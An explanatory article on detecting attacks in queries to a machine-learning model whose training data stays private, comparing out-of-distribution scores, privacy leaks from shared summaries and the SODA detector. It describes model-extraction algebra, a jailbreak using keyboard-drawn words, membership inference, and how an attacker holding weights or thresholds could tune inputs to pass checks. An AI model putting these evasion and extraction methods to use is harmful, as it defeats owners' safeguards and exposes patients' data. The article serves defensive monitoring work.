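# How the owner of an AI model can check queries for attacks when the training data stays private

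## Who holds the model, the training data and the queries

Query monitoring means inspecting the inputs that people send to a machine-learning model to find attacks. Most inputs are legitimate, and many attackers make theirs look legitimate too, so whoever inspects them needs to know what normal use looks like. The model's training data shows this most directly, but it is often confidential, and in many deployments the organisation that holds it never receives the inputs.

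Suppose a firm trains a neural network to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using X-rays that hospitals supplied on terms that forbid the firm to share them. The firm is the model's *owner* (some papers and contracts say "model provider"), which means it trained the model and holds the training data. A clinic that sends in an X-ray is a *customer*, and the X-ray is a *query*. The *host* is whoever runs the model and so receives the queries first. The attacker is usually a customer with an ordinary account, or somebody who has taken over a customer's account. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical imaging, starts from nearly the same case, a software company whose disease classifier runs in a hospital.

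The firm can run the model on its own servers and answer queries over the internet. It can place the model with a cloud company, which then deals with the customers. Or it can install a copy inside the hospital, so the X-rays never leave the building. The table shows who can normally see what.

| | Owner runs the model | Cloud company runs the model | Copy at the customer's site |
|---|---|---|---|
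| Weights (the numbers a network learns in training) | Owner | Owner; the cloud company stores a copy | Owner; customer, unless the owner encrypts the copy |
| Raw training data | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Summaries of the training data | Owner | Owner; cloud company if the owner supplies them | Owner; customer if they come with the model |
| Live queries | Owner | Cloud company; owner as far as the contract allows | Customer |
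| Outputs | Owner | Cloud company; owner as far as the contract allows | Customer |
| Account identity | Owner | Cloud company; owner as far as the contract allows | Customer knows which employee sent a query; owner knows only the customer |

A customer always sees its own queries and the answers. The same party holds both the raw training data and the live queries only when the owner runs the model.

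An older arrangement fits none of the columns. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined cloud services that trained a model on a data set the user uploaded, so the cloud company also held the training data. BigML and PredictionIO let the user download the finished model, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft only let people query it.

Whether customers download the model or query it also affects what an attacker can do. Security researchers call an attacker who can only send queries and read the answers a *black-box* attacker, and one who knows the model's internals a *white-box* attacker. A dishonest customer who installs a copy with readable weights has white-box access. He already has the file, so he doesn't need to copy the model through its answers, and he can work out a deceptive input on his own machines without leaving a trace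 in anyone's log.

### Why the training data stays private

According to Wagner and colleagues, privacy, legal limits, commercial interest and the size of the data usually make it impossible for the owner to send the training data to wherever the queries are. Doing so would remove part of the difficulty of checking them.

Privacy matters most for the X-ray firm. It received patients' images for a particular purpose, under privacy law and the hospitals' own conditions, and every extra copy could leak. The collection also has commercial value, because a competitor that obtained thousands of X-rays with their diagnoses could train a rival product without paying to gather them. Size is a smaller obstacle. The chest X-ray classifier in Wagner and colleagues' experiments used 23,345 training images, which fit on an ordinary disk. Large language models need far more data. In its taxonomy of attacks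 on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

These limits still apply when the firm reduces the images to numbers. A network represents each input internally as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and inputs that are similar in the network's terms have embeddings that lie close together. Embeddings are much easier to compare than images, but Wagner and colleagues treat the embeddings of training images as data that the owner may not share either. Coarser summaries are easier to share, such as the average embedding of all X-rays with an enlarged heart and a measure of how much individual images differ from it. These summaries lose detail from the original collection, so some researchers have looked for ways to compare a query with private data remotely.

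Such comparisons find *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those the developer used to train the model. Inputs that resemble the training data are *in-distribution*. In the chest X-ray experiment, the training images showed no medical devices, so an X-ray with a pacemaker counted as OOD even though it was not an attack. OOD detection was developed as a safety measure against unreliable predictions. Using it to detect attacks also assumes that malicious queries differ from the training data.

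### What attackers want

How well that assumption holds depends on what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) divided attacks into evasion, poisoning (corrupting the training data) and "exploratory" attacks, which include all attempts to learn about the model or its data. NIST now sorts attacks by goal. Poisoning happens before any customer sends a query, and attempts to slow a service down with inputs that take a lot of computation are a problem of capacity more than of content. That leaves four attacker goals to look for in queries.

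A rival may want the model itself. In *model extraction*, the rival sends many queries and trains a new model on the answers; when the target is a language model, people usually call this a *distillation attack*. Single queries seldom look odd. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, note that extraction methods use encyclopaedia-like text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, any of which an honest customer might send. The owner can instead look for a shift in the whole collection of queries, though even this can mislead. According to Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like a copier, and a copier who relays real users' requests may send queries that are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary use.

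Somebody else may want a wrong answer, such as a person with a false insurance claim who would like the X-ray model to find a disease that is not there. That person could use an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. NIST notes that the alteration can be too small for a human to observe, although researchers have also fooled classifiers with visible means such as stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames. The altered X-ray may therefore look normal to a radiologist. Checks that score one query at a time depend on whether its embedding also looks normal. The search for the right alteration can be easier to notice than the altered image, because a black-box attacker may have to try many variants of one image.

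Attackers can also use queries to learn about the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training set. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that somebody took part reveals the diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on the training examples, so one common method is to submit the record and conclude that it was in the set if the error falls below some threshold. This is the worst case for OOD detection because, if the attacker's guess is right, the query is a training example, and a check that measures distance from the training data should rate it as normal as any input can be. Other attacks on the data are easier to notice. An attacker who tries to reconstruct the typical image of a class by repeatedly adjusting an input until the model's confidence peaks will probably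 send many images that no clinic would send.

The remaining aim, getting help with a harmful task, hardly arises with a heart classifier. It concerns models that generate text, images or computer code, and whose owners restrict what they may produce. NIST describes a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden English word but complied when the attacker drew the word with keyboard characters. Such disguises look strange, but a harmful request may look ordinary if it is written in plain language or split into innocent-looking steps.

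A check for unfamiliar inputs will therefore block the pacemaker patient's query and allow queries that test for membership in the training data. It is more likely to catch clumsy extraction attempts, some adversarial examples and some disguised requests.

### Copying a model through its answers

NIST credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first attacks that stole models from online prediction services. Their simplest attack needs only school algebra. A logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, takes the *d* numbers that describe an input **x**, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant β, and converts the sum into a probability:

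p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)).

The services returned p with high precision. Anyone who knows **x** and p can compute ln(p / (1 − p)) = **w**·**x** + β, a linear equation in which only the *d* weights and β are unknown. So *d* + 1 suitable queries reveal the whole model, however large the training set was. On the team's test models this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the attack would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

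The team then attacked models it had trained on commercial services. It copied two models on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML with 1,150 and 4,013. Each copy agreed with its original on every input tested. Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, did not stop the attacks, but they needed more queries, up to a hundred times as many for some model types.

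The models in the study were tiny. The neural network had 2,225 weights, and it took 11,125 queries to make a copy that agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs. NIST reports later work showing that exact copying is impossible in general and that recovering even an equivalent model takes too much computation to be practical. The algebra does not work on today's large networks, so a copier settles for a model that imitates the answers well enough to be useful.

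Tramèr and colleagues also showed that training data can be recovered from a copy of a model. The formula of a kernel logistic regression model contains some of its training examples, so solving for the unknowns recovers them. The team extracted recognisable handwritten digits this way, although no service offered that type of model at the time. They also attacked a face recogniser trained on pictures of 40 people. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to the service to reconstruct one recognisable face, or about 800,000 for all 40. The team first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the service again.

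The face result applies only partly to the X-ray firm. Each class in the face recogniser was one person, so a typical image of the class was a portrait. The classes in the X-ray model are diagnoses, so the same method would produce something like a generic enlarged heart. NIST says that this kind of inversion produces images similar to the training data but cannot directly reconstruct the data. A copy of the model is a more serious danger to patients because it gives an attacker something close to white-box access, which makes other attacks on their data stronger. The firm therefore can't keep the images private just by storing them on its own servers if it also answers unlimited queries to a model trained on them. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can influence the result, reduces membership inference and reconstruction, but NIST notes that it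 does not guarantee protection against copying the model.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most checks score how abnormal each query or batch of queries is, and flag everything beyond a *threshold*. The *true positive rate* is the share of attacks that the check flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate traffic that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold raises both. When attacks are rare, a check can have a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, yet most of its flags can still be wrong. If 100 of 100,000 queries are attacks, a check with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 95 attacks and 4,995 legitimate queries, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct.

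The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a random abnormal input as more abnormal than a random normal one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. *FPR95* uses the threshold at which the check accepts 95% of normal inputs. It usually means the share of OOD inputs that the check wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on evaluating OOD detectors, defines FPR95 this way, in terms of accepting and rejecting inputs.

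AUROC and the miss rate at a fixed threshold can give very different impressions of the same check. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a well-known score called ODIN on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Its AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 89.90%, which looks good, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the check missed 50.92% of the house numbers. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.30% of the images from another collection. An owner can set a threshold using normal data alone, which fixes the false alarm rate for similar traffic, but the share of attacks missed depends on the attacks, which the owner has not seen. Humblot-Renaux et al. also point out that even a perfect AUROC means only that some threshold separates the test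 data without error, and a slightly different threshold may do badly.

False positive rates from different papers may not measure the same thing. Work on attack detection counts the attack as the "positive", so the false positive rate of 0.3% reported by Liu and colleagues means that 0.3% of the batches of purely legitimate queries set off an alarm. Many OOD papers count the *normal* input as the positive, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In these papers, a false positive is an abnormal input mistaken for a normal one, which a security team would call a miss. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes FPR95 in the same passage both as the share of OOD samples mistaken for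 normal and as a sign of the model's tendency to raise false alarms.

OOD researchers also disagree among themselves about how to define FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD inputs as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the check catches 95% of the abnormal ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for medical images, also counts OOD inputs as positives but sets the threshold where the check classifies 95% of the normal data correctly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found two papers that used the name FPR95 for different measures, and others that did not state their convention.

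Under the common definition, a check with an FPR95 of 60% would have a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5% if used as an attack detector on the same inputs. Under the convention of Hendrycks and colleagues, an FPR95 of 60% would mean that the check catches 95% of abnormal inputs but also stops 60% of legitimate ones.

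## Scoring one query with the training data or a summary of it

An owner that runs its own model has both the query and the training set, so it can measure how far the query lies from the training data. Instead of the original X-rays, it can use a stored embedding of every training image, a few averages of those embeddings, or a small second network trained to reproduce normal images. Keeping less makes the check easier to store and share, but also more dependent on assumptions about how the data is distributed.

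### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, kept the most. After training, the owner runs every training image through the network once, takes the embedding from the layer before the output, divides it by its own length so that all embeddings have length 1, and stores the result. When a query arrives, the network computes an embedding in the course of answering. The check scales it in the same way to get **z**\*, measures its distance to the stored embeddings, and takes the *k*-th smallest distance as the score:

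r_k(**z**\*) = ‖**z**\* − **z**₍k₎‖,

where **z**₍k₎ is the *k*-th closest stored embedding. The check flags the query if r_k exceeds a threshold.

The owner can set the threshold without having seen an attack. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a procedure in which the owner chooses a tolerable false positive rate α, computes r_k for each of the *n* examples in the *reference set* (the examples that a check treats as normal), sorts the results from smallest to largest and uses the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With the 23,345 chest X-rays of the DIsoN study and α = 1%, that is roughly the 23,112th smallest distance. The false positive rate will be near 1% only if the embeddings of new legitimate X-rays are spread out like those of the reference images. Because the network has fitted its training images, their embeddings may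 lie closer together than those of new patients' X-rays, so normal images kept out of training are a safer basis for the threshold.

The choice of *k* matters for rare conditions. If *k* is 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image can make a strange query look normal. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for a collection of 50,000 small photographs, so a query needs 50 similar training examples to get a low score. If only a dozen X-rays in the training set show some unusual anatomy, the fiftieth neighbour of a new X-ray showing it must be a different sort of image, and the check may flag a patient whose X-ray the model can handle correctly.

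A small collection needs little storage. If each embedding has 512 numbers of four bytes, the X-ray firm needs about 48 megabytes. ImageNet, the usual large test collection, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and their embeddings take over eight gigabytes at 2,048 numbers each. Sun and colleagues found that most of these embeddings are unnecessary. With a random 1% of them, and *k* reduced from 1,000 to 10, the check missed 54.32% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones, compared with 54.68% when it used all the embeddings. The smaller set also cut the time per image from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for scores that use only the model's output. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 mattered much more. Leaving it out raised the share of missed images by about 61 percentage points.

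### Distance to the class averages

The *Mahalanobis distance* replaces the stored examples with an average embedding for each class and a single description of how embeddings spread around their averages. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, credit its use for OOD detection to Lee and colleagues (2018). Write φ(**x**) for the embedding of an input **x**, **μ**_c for the mean embedding of class *c*, and Σ for the *covariance matrix*, a table that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The owner computes Σ from the differences between each training embedding and the mean of its own class, pooled over all classes. The squared distance of a query from class *c* is

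D²_c(**x**) = (φ(**x**) − **μ**_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(**x**) − **μ**_c),

and the score is the smallest D²_c over all classes.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal embeddings vary little. Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, and that one class has mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between the coordinates. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

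(2, 0): 2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1,
(0, 2): 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.

The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four. A threshold of 9 on the square of this distance would accept the first point and flag the second. No threshold on ordinary distance could separate them, because both points are 2 units from the mean.

With *C* classes and *d* coordinates per embedding, the owner stores a summary of C·d + d² numbers, however many images the model trained on. For two diagnoses and 512 coordinates, that is 263,168 numbers, or about one megabyte. For ImageNet with 2,048 coordinates, it is about 25 megabytes. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, checking an ImageNet photograph against the summary took 35.83 milliseconds, more than three times as long as searching through all the embeddings.

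The formula suits data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues found that the classes in their network's embeddings were not bell-shaped. Müller and Hein traced many of the score's failures to the length of the embeddings. In networks where the score did badly, the length varied much more, both within and between classes, than bell-shaped clouds would allow, and short embeddings got low distances whether or not the image was normal. Black or single-coloured images tend to have short embeddings because they activate the network only weakly. On three networks, the score failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images like these, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each failed test. It failed none when Müller and Hein scaled all embeddings to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance.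 For the X-ray firm, the unscaled score might reject an X-ray showing a pacemaker and accept a blank frame.

### Recent benchmark results

The better of the two distance scores differs between studies. When Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet with standard training, the Mahalanobis score missed 87.43% of OOD images and the nearest-neighbour score missed 54.68%. Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 ImageNet networks of many designs and five collections of OOD photographs, and the Mahalanobis score did better on average. The table gives FPR95 in its usual sense, the share of OOD images that each score wrongly accepted.

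| Score | Average of 44 networks | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability (needs no training data) | 52.7% | 27.0% | 72.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 25.8% | 77.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 19.7% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis with embeddings scaled to length 1 | 34.9% | 17.7% | 52.5% |

On its worst network, the ordinary Mahalanobis score did no better than accepting 95% of inputs at random, which would miss 95% of OOD images. Scaling reduced the miss rate on that network to 44.5%, but it made results slightly worse on three others, two of which already had well-behaved lengths.

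Even the best average is weak by the standards of attack detection. If attacks looked as unusual as these photographs, a method with that average would catch about 65% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate queries.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) helps explain why the rankings disagree. The study tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of the ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way, using eight collections of OOD images. The pairing of method and network accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of method or network alone. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%, and images of new classes that resembled the known ones were the hardest to detect. No method was best in every test, and several of the strongest performed best on the plainly trained network that researchers usually use to develop such methods.

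Detection improved with the classifier's accuracy only up to the level of the plainly trained network, then declined slightly, because training techniques that raise accuracy further can also compress the embeddings and make normal and abnormal inputs overlap. Krumpl and colleagues advise owners of models trained this way to prefer scores based on distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours and *relative* Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how far the query lies from the training data as a whole. Nearest neighbours had an average AUROC of 87.93% in their tests. That figure may be slightly too high, since they chose *k* with a validation set that contained OOD images, which an owner would not have for an unknown attack.

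All these tests used photographs of unfamiliar things, textures, handwritten digits or artificial patterns. None of the images came from an attacker trying to get past the check. An attacker with the model's weights and the class means can alter an image step by step until its embedding falls inside the threshold, and each query in a campaign to copy the model may look normal without any alteration. The benchmark figures are therefore most relevant to careless attackers, such as one who sends a medical model random noise or pictures from the wrong field.

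### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Its first half, the encoder f_e, turns an input of *k* numbers into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *k*, and its second half, the decoder f_d, tries to recover the original *k*. The owner trains it on normal data, so it learns the regularities that make normal inputs compressible. The score is the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction:

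r(**x**) = (1/k) Σᵢ (xᵢ − f_d(f_e(**x**))ᵢ)².

An autoencoder trained on chest X-rays should reproduce a chest X-ray nearly unchanged but badly distort a photograph of a cat. The owner keeps only the autoencoder's weights and a threshold, and their size depends on the network's design, not the number of training records. For each query, the host runs the autoencoder once and compares its output with the query. In *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), an autoencoder for phone sensor readings took up 2.8 megabytes, or 0.7 after compression, and needed about 0.15 milliseconds per query.

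The method assumes that the autoencoder reproduces abnormal inputs badly. This is reasonable for noise but much less so for an input that differs slightly from a normal one, because the patterns the autoencoder has learned still cover nearly all of that input.

### What the owner can hand to a host

When a cloud company or a hospital runs the model, the owner can make these comparisons only if the queries are sent back to it. The owner could instead give the host the material for the check, but the host might then learn about the patients from that material. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) treats revealing whether a record was in the training set as the smallest leak, and recovering the whole record as the largest.

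Embeddings of individual patients are the riskiest to share. According to *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks* (2022), an attacker may be able to reconstruct an input from a network's internal values. Sharing only a 1% sample, which worked well on ImageNet, would expose fewer patients because the host would hold embeddings of about 233 of the X-ray firm's 23,345 images. But the host would still hold just as much information about each patient in the sample.

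The fewer patients a class has, the less its mean hides each one. If a class has only one patient, the mean is that patient's embedding. Suppose a rare diagnosis has two patients, the class mean is (0.4, 0.1), and the host knows from its own files that one patient's embedding is (0.6, 0.3). The other is then 2 × (0.4, 0.1) − (0.6, 0.3) = (0.2, −0.1). Subtraction also works on a large class if the owner publishes the mean again after adding a patient. A host that receives the mean **μ** of 99 patients, and later the mean **μ′** of the same 99 and one more, can compute the new patient's embedding as 100**μ′** − 99**μ** if the network has not changed in between.

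Researchers have looked at this leak in *federated learning*, where several organisations train a model together without pooling their data and sometimes exchange class means. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) reports an attempt to rebuild images from such means, using a method designed for a richer kind of shared information. The reconstructions revealed little about the original images, which the paper attributes partly to the averaging and partly to how little information a short embedding carries. This is some reassurance about large classes and one method of attack, but it does not cover a host that already knows most of the patients, or one that only wants to test whether a particular person is among them. The 2022 paper on prototypical networks suggests adding random noise to the means, or not sharing the mean of a class with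 very few examples. Withholding a class does little harm to training, but a detector without that mean may score every patient with the rare diagnosis as abnormal.

The autoencoder contains no list of embeddings, but the owner trained it on the private records, and networks can memorise their training data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* shows that an attacker who knew every other training example could recover a training image from a small image classifier with 55,000 weights. The attack was on a classifier, not an autoencoder, but it is a reason not to assume that weights are free of personal data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) found that membership attacks were generally less precise for classes with more training data, so small classes are a weak point for the autoencoder too.

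Differential privacy can protect a summary as well as a trained model. Whatever an attacker already knows, according to *Covariance-Aware Private Mean Estimation Without Private Covariance Estimation* (2021), he learns little more about a person than if that person had never contributed data. The owner gets this by adding random noise large enough to hide the effect of any one record. If all embeddings have length 1, replacing one patient moves the mean of *n* embeddings by at most 2/n. In the textbook method, the owner adds bell-shaped noise to each coordinate with standard deviation

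σ = (2/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where a smaller ε means stronger protection and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 times the largest possible shift. For a class of 10,000 patients and 512 coordinates, the noise as a whole has a length of about 0.04, against a mean of length at most 1, and does little damage. For a class of 20 patients its length is about 22, and nothing useful is left of the mean.

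The Mahalanobis score needs more accurate estimates, because it magnifies errors in directions where the data vary little. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, an error of 0.5 in the mean is a quarter of a standard deviation along the first coordinate and a whole one along the second. *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (2026) proves that no private method can estimate a mean accurately by this measure from fewer records than the embedding has coordinates, if the owner does not know the covariance beforehand. With so few records, an accurate answer must lie in the narrow region that the records span. The record of someone outside the data set almost certainly lies outside that region, so the answer reveals whose records were used. A class of 300 X-rays with 512-number embeddings falls below this limit.

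Estimating the covariance privately takes even more records. According to *Fast, Sample-Efficient, Affine-Invariant Private Mean and Covariance Estimation for Subgaussian Distributions* (2023), the number needed grows in proportion to *d* without privacy and at least in proportion to *d*^1.5 with it. Leaving aside constants and the strength of the protection, *d*^1.5 is about 11,600 for 512 coordinates and 92,700 for 2,048. The X-ray firm has 23,345 images, which might be enough for a compact network but too few for a larger one. *CoinPress* (2020) offers practical methods for estimating both the mean and the covariance, but notes that users must supply rough bounds on the answer in advance, which is a major difficulty in real systems. These papers measure the effect of privacy on the number of records needed or the error of the estimates. They do not report how many more OOD inputs a detector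 would miss, so the firm would have to test that on its own data.

A summary also goes out of date. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) point out that further training shifts the embeddings, so old class means no longer match the new network. They add that methods that rely on these means often keep a set of examples to recompute them. An owner that updates its model every month must therefore also send the host a new summary each time. Each summary reveals a little more about the same patients, and under differential privacy the privacy losses from all the summaries add up.

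### SODA: a detector shipped with the model

SODA is an early design in which the owner sends the detector with the model to run on a customer's phone or other device. Atrey and colleagues were more concerned with protecting commercial secrets than patients. In one of their examples, a bank's app decides on the device which credit card to offer, and a dishonest customer could try many invented profiles to find the best offer. They simulated two kinds of attack. One used random queries to reveal every possible answer, and the other made slight changes to a genuine query to find how far it could move without changing the answer. A hundred random queries were enough to reveal all six answers of a neural network that recognised physical activities from phone sensors.

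In SODA, the autoencoder's encoder compresses the input for the main model, and its reconstruction error is one of three measurements of abnormal use. The other two are the distance between a customer's successive queries and the variety of the answers. The detector puts the three on a common scale, averages them, and compares the result with the value that the training data produced after the same number of queries. It flags the customer if the difference exceeds 20% in either direction, because queries can be suspiciously similar or suspiciously varied. The device receives the networks and some reference values from the training data, but no training records.

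The extra measurements were necessary. Atrey and colleagues rebuilt MagNet, an earlier autoencoder-based detector, and set its threshold to avoid any false alarms. It missed half of the 100 simulated attackers. These were probably the ones who made slight changes, since the random queries had much higher reconstruction errors. After 50 queries, SODA caught 94 of 100 attackers on the neural network for activities and 82 of 100 on one for handwritten digits.

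SODA raised no false alarms on the digits, but it appears to have had a false positive rate of 30% on the activities. For the activities, Atrey and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.46% and a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 91.26%. With 100 attackers, those figures fit SODA flagging nine of 30 legitimate users. The activity data came from 30 volunteers, and a training set with 70% of them leaves out nine. Atrey and colleagues do not say which users SODA flagged, but a detector that recognised only the people in its training data would also flag nine.

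On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, SODA increased the activity network's time per answer from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. The application grew from 37 to 59 megabytes, largely because of one software library. The network's accuracy fell from 94.74% to 92.90%.

Running the detector on the customer's device also gives an attacker access to it. SODA encrypts its files and regularly uploads its records, without the raw queries, so that an attacker can't start over by deleting the application. It assumes that he can't read the device's memory while the program runs. If he can, he has the reference values and the threshold, and can test and adjust his queries offline until they pass. Atrey and colleagues also left colluding attackers, more elaborate attacks and generative models to future work. Two years later, Wagner and colleagues introduced DIsoN, which leaves the training images with the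 owner and makes the comparison remotely.

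## Scoring one query with the model alone

A hospital that runs the X-ray firm's model without the training data, or any summary of it, can still see the model's answers. If it can read the weights of its copy, it can also inspect the embedding of each query. A customer of a remote service sees only what the service returns, which may be a score for every class or just the name of the predicted class.

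The checks for these situations never use the training data, but a host still needs some normal inputs to decide which scores are too extreme. The hospital can use its own past X-rays, preferably ones a radiologist has looked at, since old queries may include attacks. It needs more than a handful of them. If the threshold should reject 5% of normal images and the hospital has only 20, that 5% is one image, so one unusual patient can change the threshold a lot.

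### Probability and energy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of the probabilities the model assigns to the classes. A host that uses it flags a query when this probability is low, expecting it to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. Often it is just as high on those inputs. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a train that a classifier with no train class confidently labelled a bus.

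The score can also make legitimate inputs look suspicious because they are hard to classify. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, its average AUROC was 90.72% on normal images that the network had classified correctly, and 67.70% on those it had misclassified. The nearest-neighbour score fell less, from 89.13% to 83.96%. A heart of borderline size may get a probability near one half even if the X-ray is ordinary, so a hospital using this score would tend to flag patients whose diagnosis is uncertain.

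The *energy score* uses the logits directly:

E(**x**) = −ln Σ_j e^(z_j).

Without the minus sign this is the *log-sum-exp* of the logits, and a host flags queries where it is low. Suppose a network with three classes gives one query the logits (2, 1, 1) and another (10, 9, 9). For the first, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, which sum to 12.83. The top probability is 7.39/12.83 = 0.576, and the log-sum-exp is ln 12.83 = 2.55. For the second, every exponential is e⁸ times larger. This factor cancels in the fraction, so the top probability is again 0.576, but the log-sum-exp rises by 8 to 10.55. A threshold of 5 on the log-sum-exp would flag only the first query, while no threshold on the top probability could separate the two.

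This helps only if familiar inputs produce larger logits, and whether they do varies between networks. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores on two ImageNet classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. On a ResNet-50, the maximum probability missed 58% of OOD images and energy missed about 50%. On MobileNet, a small network for phones, they missed 78% and 71%. Lee and colleagues used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. On CLIP, energy had a slightly lower average AUROC than the maximum probability, 87.2% against 87.5%.

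A customer can't compute the energy if the service returns only probabilities. Because ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j e^(z_j), the customer can use precise probabilities to work out the differences between the logits but not their overall level, and the two queries in the example differ only in that level.

### Reconstructing features from the classifier's weights

A hospital that can read the model's weights can also examine the embedding from which the last layer computes the logits. Wang and colleagues designed *Classifier-based Feature Reconstruction* (ClaFR) for owners and hosts who can't use training data for privacy reasons. It relies on the last layer's weights, which show which directions in the embedding space distinguish the classes.

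These weights form a matrix W with one row for each of the *D* coordinates of an embedding and one column for each of the *C* classes. The host first breaks W down by *singular value decomposition*:

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how strongly the weights use each direction. The host forms the matrix U_M from the *m* directions with the largest singular values, choosing *m* so that those values make up about 90% of the sum of all the singular values. The host does this preparation once per model.

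For each query, the host scales the embedding to length 1 to get **z**, and projects it onto the directions it has kept. The reconstruction is **z**U_M U_Mᵀ, and the error is the length of whatever the projection has lost:

‖**z** − **z**U_M U_Mᵀ‖ = √(1 − S²), where S = ‖**z**U_M‖.

A large S means a small error, so the host can skip the reconstruction, compute S and flag the query if S is too low.

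In an example with three-coordinate embeddings, two classes have the weights (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The singular values are 2 and 1, and the first accounts for only two thirds of their sum, so the host keeps both directions. A query with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) lies in the plane they span, so it has S = 1 and an error of 0. A query with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) has S = 0.6 and an error of 0.8. The third coordinate of the second query has no effect on either logit, so neither the probability nor the energy depends on it.

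The table shows the share of OOD images that ClaFR and other scores wrongly accepted in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, averaged over five collections of OOD photographs. Like ClaFR, ViM measures what a projection loses, but it takes its directions from the embeddings of training images. ASH trims the query's internal activations before scoring it.

| Score | Uses training data | ResNet-50 | MobileNet |
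|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | No | 58.0% | 78.1% |
| Energy | No | 49.8% | 71.5% |
| ASH | No | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 49.9% | 56.2% |
| ViM | Yes | 68.4% | 78.7% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| ClaFR | No | 41.8% | 54.2% |

(The published ResNet-50 averages for energy and Mahalanobis, 50.77% and 81.29%, do not match the five results behind them, so the table has the corrected averages.)

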